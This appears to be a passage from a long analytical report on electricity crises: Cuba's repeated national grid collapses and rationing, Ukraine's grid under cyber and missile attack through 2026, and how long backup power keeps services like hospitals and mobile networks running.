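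Cuban officials blame the blockade for the crisis, while Marquez (2026), in *Electrical Grid Restored Across Cuba, Claims UNE*, blames decades of mismanagement. The grid was already failing, with five collapses in the roughly 15 months before the blockade. It collapsed at least eight times in the next 11 months, more than twice the earlier rate. The blockade very probably made things worse, but its effects can't be separated precisely from those of mismanagement because sanctions also restrict the spare parts that neglected plants need.

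### Thirteen national collapses

The table lists only total collapses. The times run until operators reconnected the grid, which is often well before homes have power. Dashes mark missing figures.

| Date | Trigger | Time to reconnect the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2024 | Guiteras plant failed | at least four days |
| 6 November 2024 | Hurricane Rafael | days in the storm-hit west |
| 4 December 2024 | Guiteras plant failed | about a day |
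| 14 March 2025 | Substation fault in Havana | one to two days |
| 10 September 2025 | Guiteras plant failed | about a day |
| 16 March 2026 | – | 29 hours 29 minutes |
| 21 March 2026 | – | – |
| 6 July 2026 | – | about two days |
| 10 July 2026 | – | 38 hours |
| 14 July 2026 | Felton unit 1 failed | – |
| Early August 2026 (two collapses) | – | – |
| 18 September 2026 | Two transmission lines failed | 14 hours 45 minutes |

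Published counts of total grid collapses in 2026 range from six to nine, and eight is the best-supported figure. Infobae's *Nueva falla en una línea de transmisión* (2026) cites the news site CiberCuba's tally of at least eight: two in March, three in July, two in August and one in September. EFE also counts eight, and lists eight partial collapses separately. The Associated Press called the September collapse "at least" the sixth since January, which is compatible with eight, while the Greek site Dnews's *Νέο μπλακάουτ στην Κούβα* (2026) called it the seventh. In early December, América TeVé's *DÍAZ-CANEL PROMETE EMPLEO Y “JUSTICIA SOCIAL” con la transición energética* (2026) put the total at nine but gave no date for a ninth.

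Counts of grid collapses over longer periods depend on the starting date. By 14 July 2026, 14ymedio's *Colapsa el sistema eléctrico* (2026) had counted ten in under two years. Diario de Cuba's *Cuba sufre el tercer colapso de su sistema eléctrico en ocho días* (2026) counted eleven because it started from a collapse in September 2022.

A partial collapse on 4 February cut off four eastern provinces with about 3.4 million people, according to 14ymedio's *Santiago de Cuba y Guantánamo se desconectan del SEN* (2026). On 4 March, a failure at Guiteras blacked out more than half of the country.

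### Why one failure spreads across the island

UNE's daily forecasts suggest that it keeps very little reserve. For the evening of 13 November, it expected 900 megawatts of supply and 2,800 of demand, a shortage of 1,900, and planned to cut 1,930, according to Infobae's *La central Ernesto Guevara queda completamente fuera del sistema eléctrico* (2026). Planned cuts also exceeded the shortage by 30 megawatts in six other forecasts between mid-October and early December, probably because operators try to hold that much spare output.

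That is far too little to cover the loss of a large unit. Infobae's *Una avería en la línea de 110 kilovoltios deja sin electricidad* (2026) reports that Guiteras was producing 180 megawatts before it broke down on 11 November. UNE had expected a total of 1,085 megawatts for the evening of 9 November, so one unit was supplying about a sixth of the country's electricity. By comparison, the first group of plants to disconnect in Spain in 2025 was producing about 1.4 percent of national demand.

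The speed at which frequency falls depends on how much generation is lost compared with how much is still spinning. Suppose, as in the Spanish example, that each machine stores energy equal to three seconds of its full output. Cuba's grid runs at 60 hertz, so losing 180 megawatts out of 1,085 gives:

Initial fall = 60 × (180 ÷ 905) ÷ (2 × 3) ≈ 2 hertz per second

If Cuba had enough plants running to meet its full demand of 2,850 megawatts, the same loss would lower frequency by only about 0.7 hertz per second. With more plants running, the grid would also be more likely to have spare capacity.

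Automatic load shedding is less useful on a grid like this. When operators have already cut two-thirds of demand, most local lines are off, and many of those still on serve hospitals and other customers that operators want to protect.

The official account of the 14 July collapse fits this pattern. Felton's first unit disconnected, frequency swung sharply, and the rest of the grid went down. The cause of the 6 July collapse is less clear. *Massive Blackout* (Jimenez, 2026) says UNE reported no faults in the thermal units that had been running. In Cubadebate's *Las caídas del SEN no responden a errores operacionales* (2026), De la O Levy denied that operating errors had caused any of the collapses. He is not a neutral judge of his own ministry's utility, but with 30 megawatts in reserve, even operators who made no errors would have trouble preventing collapses.

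A collapse can also damage the plants that operators need for the restart. Guiteras had a new boiler leak after the 14 July collapse. The September collapse punctured its economizer, the part that preheats water for the boiler. Marquez reports that the boiler had to cool for nearly 72 hours before crews could start work. Such damage left the grid with even less generation and made another collapse more likely, which may help explain why three collapses happened within eight days in July.

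### Restarting with hospitals first

At 13:52 on 18 September, two transmission lines from Matanzas failed one after the other in unstable weather. The grid split into a western and an eastern part, and both had collapsed within about five minutes.

Cuba has no neighbouring grid to draw on, so operators had to use black start. According to *Reportan desconexión total del sistema electroenergético nacional* (2026), by the Cuban state radio station CMHW, they began with units that burn gas from Cuba's oil wells. Three were running by 16:30. These supplied the Ernesto Guevara plant east of Havana, whose second unit joined the grid at 19:56, six hours after the collapse. After Spain's blackout, the first thermal plant rejoined the grid in under three hours.

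Local crews set up small power islands, which Cuban officials call microsystems, to supply a few chosen lines without waiting for the large plants. Cubadebate's *Así avanza el restablecimiento SEN, jornada del 19 de septiembre* (2026) reports that one in Las Tunas restored power at 19:17 to a hospital complex and to the control centre that manages the province's supply. In Cienfuegos, the local power company gave priority to two hospitals, the phone company and the state oil company, according to *Cuba's Power Grid Faces Slow Recovery After Eighth Nationwide Blackout in 2026* (Morales, 2026). The Matanzas power company warned that power might come and go while its microsystem was unstable.

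These islands let a hospital have power hours before the national grid is working. They are also easier to balance than a whole city, because operators choose which customers to connect. But they need fuel, and operators have to synchronize them with one another later. 14ymedio's *La provincia de Granma en apagón por un disparo en la línea* reports that when Granma province lost its grid connection in November, hospitals and water pumps ran on their own generators instead. Those generators also need fuel, so a shortage can shut down both them and the islands.

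The priorities were visible in Havana at 08:10 the next morning, when all 46 hospitals had power but only 48 percent of the city's customers did. Thirteen of the 18 main water pumping systems were running, up from six in a slightly earlier update. According to CiberCuba, operators had reconnected the national grid at about 04:40, three and a half hours before the 08:10 figures.

UNE then announced that the grid was connected throughout the country, but people replied online that they still had no electricity. Some had been without it for days, since before the collapse. Restoring the grid in Spain gave nearly everyone electricity again, but in Cuba it only returns people to the shortage they had before the collapse.

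### Living with two to five hours a day

UNE expected to have 1,058 megawatts on the evening of 1 December, about 38 percent of demand. If it had that share all day and divided it equally, everyone would have power for about nine hours. But some lines have to stay on. Suppose customers who account for 25 percent of demand keep their power all day. That leaves 13 percent for the other 75 percent:

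24 × (13 ÷ 75) ≈ 4 hours a day

Even a grid that meets more than a third of demand can therefore leave most homes without power for 20 hours a day. EFE reports daily cuts of more than 20 hours in much of Cuba. In parts of Granma in November, people had gone more than 60 hours without power, and the local company could promise at most two hours of electricity at a time, when it was available. The journalist Yoani Sánchez reported in late October that her line in Havana had been without power for 40 hours.

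People cook, charge phones and fill water containers during the hours they have power, and cold load pickup makes demand surge when power returns. De la O Levy said in July that about 13,000 of Havana's 33,000 local transformers were overloaded. When a transformer fails, its customers have no power even during their scheduled hours.

Homes can lose their water too, because a supply period may be too short to fill a building's tanks. "There isn't enough food, there's no water, there's no electricity," Mercedes Rodriguez, a 60-year-old worker in Havana, told the Associated Press. In TV Azteca's *Crisis energética en Cuba* (2026), families cook with firewood on the pavement, food rots in fridges and some people recharge phones for a fee. Havana's piped cooking gas was also disrupted on 18 September, according to 14ymedio's *Nuevo apagón total en Cuba por el colapso del sistema eléctrico* (2026).

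The fuel shortage and blackouts have also reduced working hours, limited transport and led airlines to cancel flights. América TeVé cites a United Nations forecast that Cuba's economy will shrink by 10.3 percent in 2026. The consultancy Oxford Economics expects it to shrink another 2.5 percent in 2027, with food prices rising by 55 percent, according to Infobae's *Oxford Economics prevé que la economía cubana se contraiga un 2.5%* (2026). A weak currency, poor harvests and a drop in money sent by relatives abroad are also contributing to the decline.

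The human rights group Cubalex recorded 766 protests in 141 municipalities in the first half of 2026, more than four a day. In October, residents of Cabañas, a town west of Havana, protested twice in less than four days over long power cuts. The government has nevertheless kept functioning. On 29 July, when UNE cut off 74 percent of demand, the National Assembly met in Havana.

Cuba's population has fallen from about 11.2 million in 2020 to 9.4 million, mostly through emigration. National blackouts cannot have caused most of this decline, because much of it came before the first collapse in the table, but long daily cuts were already one reason people left. Leaving became harder in February 2026, when Nicaragua, a common first stop for Cubans heading north, ended visa-free entry. Most Cubans cannot simply fly to a place with a working grid, as Puerto Ricans could.

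### What the blackouts may have done to health

The Associated Press reports serious public health consequences but gives no number of deaths. There is good reason to expect some, because deaths rose among people with heart disease and other illnesses in earlier blackouts in New York and Puerto Rico, and many Cubans have had cuts for far longer than New Yorkers did in 2003. The death rates from those blackouts cannot simply be applied to Cuba, though, because Cubans have power for part of most days and hospitals get priority.

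An excess-death estimate for Cuba would be as hard to interpret as Puerto Rico's, because almost everyone has long power cuts, and shortages of food and fuel could also raise deaths. Many emigrants are young adults, so the death rate could also rise simply because the remaining population is older.

Care can be disrupted even when every hospital has power. Surgeons also need clean water, working sterilizers and colleagues who can get to work, and the official count of hospitals with power does not include postponed operations. A patient sent home after surgery may have no power for the lift or for a fridge to store medicine.

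### Solar panels and batteries

Cuba has built 144 solar parks, largely with Chinese equipment, that can in theory produce more than 1,000 megawatts. On 12 November, their output peaked at 345 megawatts and totaled 2,220 megawatt-hours. For another day, TV Yumurí's *Afectación de 1.790 MW para el pico de este lunes* lists a peak of 599 megawatts and a total of 3,856 megawatt-hours. On those two days, the parks supplied about 4 to 6 percent of the electricity Cuba would need each day to end the cuts.

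Solar power saves fuel during the day, but the worst shortages come after dark. The electricity company in Artemisa, the province west of Havana, acknowledged in September that it could not reduce power cuts below 18 hours a day even with its solar parks working fully.

Batteries may help more with collapses than with the daily shortage. On 26 November the government opened a 50-megawatt Chinese-made battery in Havana. It could cover less than 3 percent of a typical evening shortage, but it is larger than the 30 megawatts that operators seem to hold in reserve. Batteries can also respond in a fraction of a second. In September, operators had already used a battery near Matanzas to help restore power to a hospital. A few more batteries the size of Havana's might prevent some collapses if operators keep them charged instead of using them to shorten the evening cuts.

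Solar panels and batteries can also protect individual households, as in Puerto Rico, but buying imported equipment requires foreign currency, and a dollar costs about 1,000 pesos on the informal market. People with relatives abroad or a business that earns dollars are probably best able to buy the equipment.

### How far a little electricity goes

A shortage of generation forced UNE to cut power throughout 30 November, by as much as 1,821 megawatts. That was slightly less than in September, when the daily maximum was usually above 2,000 megawatts, but demand was also lower in the cooler weather. UNE has given no date for an end to the cuts.

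Cuba is strong evidence that a state can survive many months of severe electricity shortage. The government still decides who gets power, and crews have restarted the grid after every collapse, with hospitals among the first to get power back. People have adapted to a few hours of supply, but they have lost work, food has spoiled, and getting water and cooking take a lot of time.

Cuba's experience suggests that a population can live badly on perhaps a third of its normal electricity for a long time, but it is weak evidence about how long people could last with none. Even two hours of power a day can be enough to charge a phone or pump a day's water, and people who know that power will eventually return can plan around the cuts. Cuba also has a warm climate, so long cuts do not leave people freezing in their homes, as they can in Kyiv, where power is also rationed. Food, some fuel and money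 from relatives still arrive from countries with working grids.

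## Ukraine, 2015-2026: a grid under deliberate attack

Ukraine's grid fails mainly because Russia keeps damaging it, whereas Cuba's fails because its plants are old and short of fuel. Hackers cut off power in Ukraine twice before Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, and Russian missiles and drones have hit the grid every winter since October 2022. Ukrainian households went without electricity for 1,951 hours in 2025, more than a fifth of the year, according to *Energy System Resilience*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency.

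### Two cyberattacks and a quick recovery

On 23 December 2015, hackers disconnected substations belonging to three local distribution companies in western Ukraine, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Kessler (2016) observed in *Lessons Learned from the Power Outage in Ukraine* that it looked to those customers like an ordinary winter outage. Most had power back in less than six hours.

The companies could not rely on their control systems, so they sent staff to the substations to close the circuit breakers by hand. SANS, a cybersecurity training institute, reported that all service was back within three to six hours. The computers took months to recover fully, according to lecture notes from LMU (2026). *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)*, from the NATO-affiliated research centre CCDCOE, says that the companies still had to operate under constraints after power returned.

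A second attack, in December 2016, cut power to part of Kyiv for a little over an hour. Engineers again restored it by operating equipment by hand.

E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from the North American electricity industry's security centre, rated the 2015 attack's impact on the power system as low because the outage affected few of the country's customers and lasted only hours. The impact was probably critical for the three companies attacked.

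Manual restoration worked because the equipment was intact and the staff knew how to run it without computers. SANS warned that companies more reliant on automation might not be able to restore large areas this way. Manual restoration would also be much harder after a grid collapse. In 2015 the rest of Ukraine's grid was running normally, so closing a breaker was enough to restore power to a town. Crews restarting a collapsed grid would also have to balance generation and demand, without a control room.

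Ukraine has stopped later cyberattacks that could have affected millions of people, according to the IEA. Missiles and drones have done far more harm than cyberattacks. In 2025, households went without power for a total of more than 300 times the length of the longest outage in the 2015 cyberattack.

### Four winters of missiles and drones

Russia's strikes in October and November 2022 mostly damaged the high-voltage network. Kyiv lost power for four to eight hours a day, according to Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business news site, and crews got substations working again with mobile transformers and temporary fixes.

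On 23 November 2022, a wave of missiles left most of the country without power. All three nuclear plants that Ukraine still controlled disconnected from the grid. Crews reconnected them within about two days, but on the evening of 25 November President Volodymyr Zelensky said that six million customers still had no power, roughly half as many as on the first night. After its 2025 blackout, Spain restored power to nearly everyone in about 18 hours. Recovery was slower in Ukraine, where operators had to restart a collapsed grid while crews were still repairing it, and afterwards there was too little electricity for everyone.

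From the second winter, the strikes also damaged turbines and boilers, which take longer to repair (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, *Lessons from last winter*, 2026). Ukraine lost 9 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, equal to half of its peak winter demand. That year, the IEA's *10 key energy actions that can help safeguard Ukraine’s fragile energy security* reported that more than two-thirds of the country's pre-war capacity was unavailable.

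Even so, Ukraine got through most of the following winter without regular rationing. DiXi Group, a Kyiv think tank, credits the more than 15 gigawatts of capacity available when that winter began. The next year showed that starting the winter with that much capacity is little guarantee against rationing.

| Period | Available generating capacity | Rationing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of winter 2024-25 | more than 15 GW | no widespread, regular cuts |
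| Government forecast for winter 2025-26 | 17.6 GW | – |
| Mid-January 2026 | about 11 GW | severe |
| Forecast for winter 2026-27 | 19.6 GW | most regions by 4 December |

These figures come from different organizations, which may not count the same plants, but the gap between the forecast of 17.6 gigawatts and the 11 that Ukraine had in January is too large for that to explain. Russia also keeps attacking plants after crews repair them.

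### Kyiv at minus 18

On 9 January 2026, an overnight attack left 6,000 apartment buildings in Kyiv without heating. The table uses figures from the mayor, Vitali Klitschko, and from Zelensky, as reported in The Kyiv Independent's *‘The situation now is the worst’* (2026) and by Novaya Gazeta Europe (2026).

| Date | Apartment buildings without heating |
|---|---|
| 9 January | 6,000 |
| 12 January | about 800 |
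| 20 January | more than 4,000 |
| 22 January | about 3,000 |

Crews restored heat to about 5,200 buildings in three days, but new attacks undid much of that work. By 20 January, more than a million people in the city had no electricity, and temperatures had fallen to -18°C and lower.

Another mass attack followed on 7 February. The Kyiv Independent's *'Situation remains difficult'* (2026) reported the next day that people in Kyiv had been getting only one and a half to two hours of power a day for several days.

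A national shortage of generation cannot explain cuts that long. In mid-January, demand reached 18 gigawatts and capacity was about 11, a shortage of 7. If operators had shared it equally, ignoring imports, each customer would have lost:

24 × (7 ÷ 18) ≈ 9 hours a day

If customers who account for a quarter of demand kept their power all day, the others would share the same shortage:

24 × (7 ÷ 13.5) ≈ 12 hours a day

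Stubbe and colleagues found that the average outage across Ukraine's regions was indeed almost 12 hours on 8 February. The match is partly luck, because demand varies through the day and the capacity figure is from several weeks earlier. But customers in Kyiv were without power for about 22 hours. Most of the extra ten hours must have come from damage to the plants, lines and substations serving the city, and electricity available elsewhere could not make up for that damage.

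The average outage fell below two hours a day by late February or early March. Repairs helped, and milder weather probably did too.

### Nuclear plants and power from Europe

Huxiu puts the nine reactors under Ukrainian control at about 7.5 gigawatts, roughly two-thirds of the capacity available in mid-January. Reuters' *Ukraine's grid operator says energy situation has 'significantly' worsened* (2026) somewhat overstates this by saying the grid relies "almost entirely" on nuclear power, but rationing would have been far worse without the reactors. Their output also depends on the lines and substations around them, and after the February attack the nuclear plants were still partly disconnected from the grid.

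Ukraine joined its grid to continental Europe's in March 2022, three weeks into the full-scale invasion. In early 2026 Ukraine and Moldova could together import up to 2,450 megawatts. Ukraine's 85 percent share, about 2,080 megawatts, was less than 12 percent of its peak demand.

At first Ukraine did not use all of its import capacity. On 13 January operators planned outages of about ten hours across the country, yet imports reached the limit in only four hours. In eight other hours, more than 1,000 megawatts went unused, according to Green Deal Ukraina (2026), the research project that also published Stubbe and colleagues' work. It warned that incorrect data might be one explanation.

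A price cap on Ukraine's wholesale market probably also limited imports, because importers couldn't charge enough to make some purchases from Europe worthwhile. After the cap was raised on 17 January, average imports rose from 775 megawatts to more than 1,700. The worsening shortage may have caused some of that increase, but the cap seems likely to have made the blackouts longer.

### Repairing the same equipment again

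Crews often repaired high-voltage equipment within hours or days, using reserve parts and improvised solutions. The work is dangerous, and more than 300 energy workers have died since 2022. Interviewees for another Green Deal Ukraina report estimated a staff shortage of 25 to 30 percent at critical infrastructure, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *РФ станом на лютий 2026р здійснила майже 5,8 тис. атак на енергосистему*.

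Repeated damage makes each repair harder. Denys Sakva, an energy analyst in Kyiv, told the Kyiv Independent that spare parts run out and crews cannot keep taking them from other plants. Olena Pavlenko, head of DiXi Group, said ice had also made repairs to cables and grids two to four times more complicated.

Other countries have sent Ukraine a great deal of equipment, and Ukraine has also bought its own. It had imported over 2.5 billion euros' worth of batteries by September 2025 and spent even more on generators and engines. In January 2026, the European Commission announced 447 emergency generators for hospitals, shelters and other critical services. They cost about 8,300 euros each, so they can power a building or part of one but cannot replace a power plant. High-voltage transformers and switchgear are much harder to get because manufacturers have long waiting lists.

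Air defence reduces the number of repairs, and IEA's *Ukraine’s Energy Security* (2025) calls it the best protection for energy equipment. According to Fakti.bg's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine ahead of winter* (2026), Russia has begun using faster, jet-powered drones, and Ukraine's air force says it shoots down 85 to 90 percent of them during concentrated attacks but sometimes only 50 to 60 percent in bad weather or when they come from several directions. The share that gets through can therefore rise from 10–15 percent to 40–50 percent, which could triple the damage without Russia launching more drones.

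### Rationing by the hour

For planned cuts, most regional companies divide their customers into six groups and switch them off in turn. If one group is always off, each customer loses a sixth of the day, or four hours. On 3 December 2026, the national grid operator, Ukrenergo, ordered cuts of between half a group and three and a half groups, depending on the region, as UNN's *On December 3, outage schedules will be in effect in Ukraine* (2026) reported:

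24 × (0.5 ÷ 6) = 2 hours

24 × (3.5 ÷ 6) = 14 hours

Power companies publish the outage times in advance, so people know when they can cook or take the lift. Separate limits cap how much power businesses may use, usually without cutting them off completely.

Schedules work only when operators can predict the shortage. After an attack, they may have 3 to 15 minutes to reduce demand, according to UA.News' *In Ukraine, on December 1, power outages will affect up to 3.5*. They then order emergency cuts of unpredictable length, and power is much less useful to households that can't plan for it. Kyiv had such cuts in early February.

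### Small heat plants, batteries and heated tents

Some cities got through the winter better because they had small local plants. Zaporizhzhia connected 12.5 megawatts of small generators to its heating system so that its large boiler plants could keep running without the grid. Kharkiv merged its water and heating companies so that the generators at heating sites could also power water pumps. The part of Kyiv west of the river coped better after attacks on the large heating plants, partly because it already had small boiler houses.

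In Mykolaiv, the water company ran pumps through a blackout of about 12 hours on 14 January with a 205-kilowatt-hour battery and some solar panels. Between 5 and 15 January, the panels produced 344 kilowatt-hours, about 17 percent of what the site used. Its average use was therefore:

(344 ÷ 0.17) ÷ 11 days ≈ 184 kilowatt-hours a day

A full battery could run the site for about 27 hours. The panels alone could not have kept the site running in midwinter, so the battery needed a few hours of grid power every day or so to recharge. This setup works well when a city's power is rationed but poorly when there is no grid power at all.

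Homes had much less protection. In January 2026 thousands of buildings lost their heating. In February the government paid for batteries, inverters and other equipment in 400 apartment buildings in and around Kyiv, and more than 1,150 homeowner associations applied.

For people in cold flats, the authorities put up heated tents called "points of invincibility", where anyone could get warm and charge a phone. They were probably one of the cheapest ways to save lives, because one generator and heater could serve many people. But they did not help people on upper floors who could not manage the stairs.

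### When the heating and water stopped

More than 30 percent of Ukrainian households rely on district heating. A central plant heats water, and electric pumps send it through pipes to the radiators in each building. The system is efficient, but it stops if the plant fails or the pumps lose power. In hard frost, the standing water can then freeze and burst the pipes, so crews sometimes have to drain and repair a building's plumbing before they can turn the heat back on.

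According to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*, the UN human rights office found that hundreds of thousands of people had no heat or hot water for weeks last winter, while temperatures fell below -20°C. The 2021 power cuts in Texas, in similar cold, lasted four days at most.

The loss of heating plants makes the electricity shortage worse at the coldest time of year, because people without heating plug in electric heaters if they have power. One 1.5-kilowatt heater in each of 200,000 flats would add 300 megawatts of demand, about a seventh of Ukraine's electricity import capacity.

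Tall buildings also lost water when their pumps stopped, as in New York in 2003. Kyiv's water supply failed on 1 December 2026. UA.News' *Kyiv is experiencing widespread power, water, and heating outages* (2026) reports that the water company blamed the power grid and said pressure would return gradually once the power was stable. That day, 11 of the city's hospitals ran on their own generators, boilers and wells and still provided full care.

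Backup generators meant for emergencies came into daily use. If a building gets two hours of grid power a day, its generator has to cover the other 22. Manufacturers typically rate standby generators for about 200 hours of use a year, a limit that a generator would have reached in nine days on Kyiv's February schedule. Ukrenergo said in January that the main grid's equipment was also working "at the limits of its capabilities", with heavy overloads on what was still running.

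### Autumn 2026: enough electricity, broken lines

Russia stepped up its attacks again after the summer. Strikes on 13 and 14 October temporarily cut power to 600,000 people in Kyiv, and *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine's energy grid this winter* (Culverwell, 2026) described a new campaign to disconnect the capital. The year's largest attack so far on Ukraine's energy system, on 3 November, damaged equipment in ten regions and stopped three thermal plants owned by DTEK, the country's largest private energy company, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Russia unleashes biggest mass attack on Ukraine's energy this year* (2026).

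Four days later, Zelensky said Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used. Exports rose by 40.5 percent in the first full week of November, to 61,400 megawatt-hours (UA.News, *The power outage schedules for November 15 will be in effect*, 2026), or about 365 megawatts on average. Yet Kyiv and much of the north, east and centre were short of power because strikes had damaged the substations and lines that should have delivered it.

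By 1 December, the length of power cuts varied widely between regions. Some customers in the Lviv region, near Poland, had planned cuts of two hours that day, while those in the Dnipropetrovsk region in the east had cuts of 10 to 18 hours, according to Focus' *Від двох до 18 годин у темряві*. Electricity imported from Europe arrives in the west and helps the east only if the lines across the country can carry it.

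DTEK said its workers restored power to nearly 8 million households in Kyiv and four regions in November (UA.News, *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter*, 2026). The total probably counts many homes more than once, because they lost power again after each attack. Damage to high-voltage lines also left about 40 percent of Kyiv's apartment buildings without heating when the first severe cold arrived.

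DiXi Group expects a shortage at some point this winter whatever happens. Interfax-Ukraine's *Russian attacks could deepen power deficit to 5.67 GW* gives its three scenarios:

| Scenario to March 2027 | Largest shortage |
|---|---|
| Moderate weather, no major new losses of generation | 2.57 GW |
| Heavier attacks | 5.67 GW |
| Heavier attacks and a long cold spell | 6.67 GW |

Demand would exceed supply in 8 percent of hours in the first scenario and 68 percent in the second. Even the worst case is slightly milder than the 7-gigawatt shortage of January 2026. These forecasts are probably too optimistic for people in Kyiv. DiXi Group says the first scenario leaves out the damage to substations around large cities, which was already the main cause of blackouts in November.

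Ukraine has added about 400 megawatts of small gas-fired generators since last winter, along with more batteries. Connecting them has often taken months, and few can run as a power island, supplying their neighbourhood independently when the main grid fails.

### Deaths, work and departures

There is no well-established estimate of how many people Ukraine's blackouts have killed. Reports usually count only people killed in the strikes themselves, such as at least four on 9 January and five in Kyiv on 1 December. An excess-death study would be even harder than in Puerto Rico, because the war also kills people directly, millions have left the country, and Ukraine has not held a census since 2001.

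Some deaths from cold and interrupted care are very likely. Texas probably had several hundred excess deaths in a week, though its outages were shorter. Kyiv's residents had more warning, more experience of cold winters and heated places to go, so the Texas death rate is not a reliable guide to theirs, and any specific number would be a guess.

Klitschko estimated that 600,000 people, roughly a fifth of Kyiv's population of some 3 million, left the city between the start of January and about 22 January 2026. He had urged residents who could leave temporarily to do so, though the city's military administration said there was no evacuation order. His figure may be roughly right, but he was also warning of a "humanitarian catastrophe" and had reason to stress how bad things were. It also does not show how many people came back. As in Puerto Rico, leaving probably saved some lives.

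The blackouts have clearly cost businesses money, but those losses are hard to separate from the rest of the war's damage. Ukraine's economy shrank by almost 30 percent in 2022, when Russia invaded and occupied industrial areas. It then grew by about 5 percent in 2023 and 3 percent in 2024, when it lost 9 gigawatts of generation. This growth shows that factories and shops kept operating, but foreign aid and military spending supported it, so it isn't evidence that the blackouts did little harm.

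Evidence on Ukrainians' willingness to fight is mixed. In Gallup polls, the share who wanted to fight until victory fell from 73 percent in 2022 to 38 percent in 2024 and 24 percent in July 2025. By then, 69 percent wanted a negotiated end to the war as soon as possible.

Blackouts may have contributed to this change but do not seem to have been the main cause. Support for fighting on fell another 14 points between the 2024 and 2025 polls, even though the winter between them was the one with little regular rationing. Military losses and doubts about American support are at least equally plausible explanations. Wanting negotiations also does not mean accepting Russia's terms. Popova (2026), in *The winter war*, reported that Ukraine had proposed halting the fighting along the current front line and that Russia's foreign minister rejected this again in September.

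The polls came before the much harder winter of 2025-26, and the evidence about morale in Kyiv since then is mostly anecdotal. *'Kyiv is not ready for this'* (Doluda, 2026) describes residents who plan their days around strikes and outages and fear for their heat, sewage and food. Some have left again. Ukraine has kept resisting, but that does not show that people can endure any number of such winters.

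### Would Ukraine have held out alone?

Four years of attacks have not paralyzed Ukraine. Its government and army still function, its hospitals still treat patients, and crews reduced the average outage from 12 hours to under two in about a month last winter. Parts of Kyiv came much closer to paralysis in January and February, when people had almost no electricity and no heat for days or weeks. They could survive partly because the rest of the city and country still worked well enough to send generators and repair crews or take them in.

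Some of this strength came from the very large grid Ukraine inherited from the Soviet Union. If the 19.6 gigawatts forecast for this winter are about half of pre-war capacity, Ukraine started the war with roughly 39 gigawatts, more than twice its recent peak demand. It could therefore lose a lot of equipment before shortages became constant. Few countries have that much spare capacity. Demand had also fallen because people had left and industry had shrunk.

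The effect of imports is easier to estimate than that of other outside support. If 1,700 megawatts had not arrived in a winter when 13.5 gigawatts of demand shared the cuts, each of those customers would have lost about another three hours a day:

24 × (1.7 ÷ 13.5) ≈ 3 hours

That is serious, though probably not enough on its own to turn rationing into paralysis. Donated equipment and air defence probably mattered more over four years. Without replacement transformers, damage from each winter would have carried over into the next, and without foreign interceptor missiles the damage would have been much greater. Ukraine might well have kept its grid working through one winter without this help, but it is much harder to see how it could have done so through four. By November 2026 it was again short of the missiles that stop ballistic attacks.

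## How long backup generators and their fuel last

The Kyiv hospitals that kept working through the outage of 1 December 2026 relied on backup generation, meaning the batteries, generators or solar panels that supply a building or service when the grid fails. A battery typically lasts a few hours. A diesel generator can run until it breaks down or its tank is empty, so in a long blackout a hospital may lose power if a fuel tanker doesn't arrive in time.

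### When each service begins to fail

The table lists services in roughly the order they start to fail after a sudden, complete loss of grid power. The times are approximate and apply to typical sites. Well-equipped sites can last much longer.

| Service | Begins to fail after | Legal requirement | Normal practice | Recorded performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel stations | Seconds | Rarely any | Most pumps have no backup | Puerto Rico, 2017: 79% open after a month |
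| Card payments | Seconds to hours | EU banks need continuity plans, but shops have no set hours | Generators at data centres, few at shops | Spain, 2025: terminals severely affected |
| Mobile masts | Minutes to 8 hours | Spain: none in 2025, 4 hours proposed | Batteries for about 2 to 6 hours | Spain, 2025: 12% of users on the worst network without service after 2 hours |
| Refrigerated food and medicines | About 4 hours in a home fridge | EU medicine wholesalers must control temperature | Generators at large cold stores, none in most homes | Cuba, 2026: food rotted in fridges |
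| Water and sewage | Minutes in tall buildings, hours to a day elsewhere | US: emergency plans for all but the smallest utilities | Raised tanks, generators at main plants | Cleveland and Detroit, 2003: lost water pressure |
| Telephone exchanges | Hours to days | Spain: 12 or 24 hours proposed for key sites | Batteries and a generator | New York, 2003: landlines generally worked |
| Hospitals | One to several days | Portugal: 72 hours proposed | Generators with fuel for a few days | New York, 2003: some generators failed |
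| Nuclear-plant cooling | About a week | Several independent diesel generators | Fuel for seven days at US plants | Spain, 2025: all seven units kept essential power |

A card payment can fail even if the shop's terminal has a charged battery, because the terminal also needs a phone or internet connection. IEEE ComSoc's *España hit with major telecom blackout after power outage April 28th* (2025) lists payment terminals among the systems that the Iberian blackout severely affected. People can pay in cash for a while, but cash machines need electricity too.

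Standard American advice is that, without power, a closed fridge keeps food safe for about four hours and a full freezer for about two days. Most insulin stays usable for about four weeks at room temperature, but many vaccines have to stay between 2 and 8°C.

Water utilities can store water in raised tanks, which often hold about a day's normal use and drain by gravity. Sewage causes problems sooner in low-lying areas, where pumps have to lift it. People keep flushing while the pumps are off, and the chambers that feed the pumps can overflow within hours. Utilities often have too many of these small pumping stations to give each a permanent generator, so crews move portable ones between them.

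Telephone exchanges usually have good backup power, but their customers may still be unable to make calls. Old copper lines carried enough power from the exchange to run a simple phone, whereas a modern home line depends on a router that stops when the household loses power. Vodafone Spain said on the evening of the 2025 blackout that its control centres and data centres were still working, according to TelecomTV's *Iberian outage highlights power security challenges for network operators*. By then, many of its customers had no signal.

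The main American accreditation body expects hospitals to plan for 96 hours without outside help, but does not require them to store 96 hours of fuel. They can plan to use less power or evacuate instead. Florida has a stricter rule for nursing homes, which must be able to keep residents cool for 96 hours. The state made that rule after residents died in a home that lost its air conditioning during Hurricane Irma.

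### Mobile networks on 28 April 2025

The Iberian blackout left an unusually detailed record of batteries running out. In *How Spain's Mobile Networks Performed During the Iberian Grid Collapse*, Kehoe (2025) of Ookla, which measures internet performance, used signal readings that phones recorded in the background to estimate how many users could not connect to any mast.

Before the blackout, fewer than 0.5 percent of mobile users in Spain had no service. The share rose within 30 minutes as sites with little or no backup shut down, including small antennas on city streets with no room for a battery. After two hours, about 12 percent of users on the worst-affected network had no service. Losses then grew more slowly for several hours, until the batteries ran out at large masts covering wide areas. Between 21:00 and 22:00, in many parts of Spain, more than half of users had no service.

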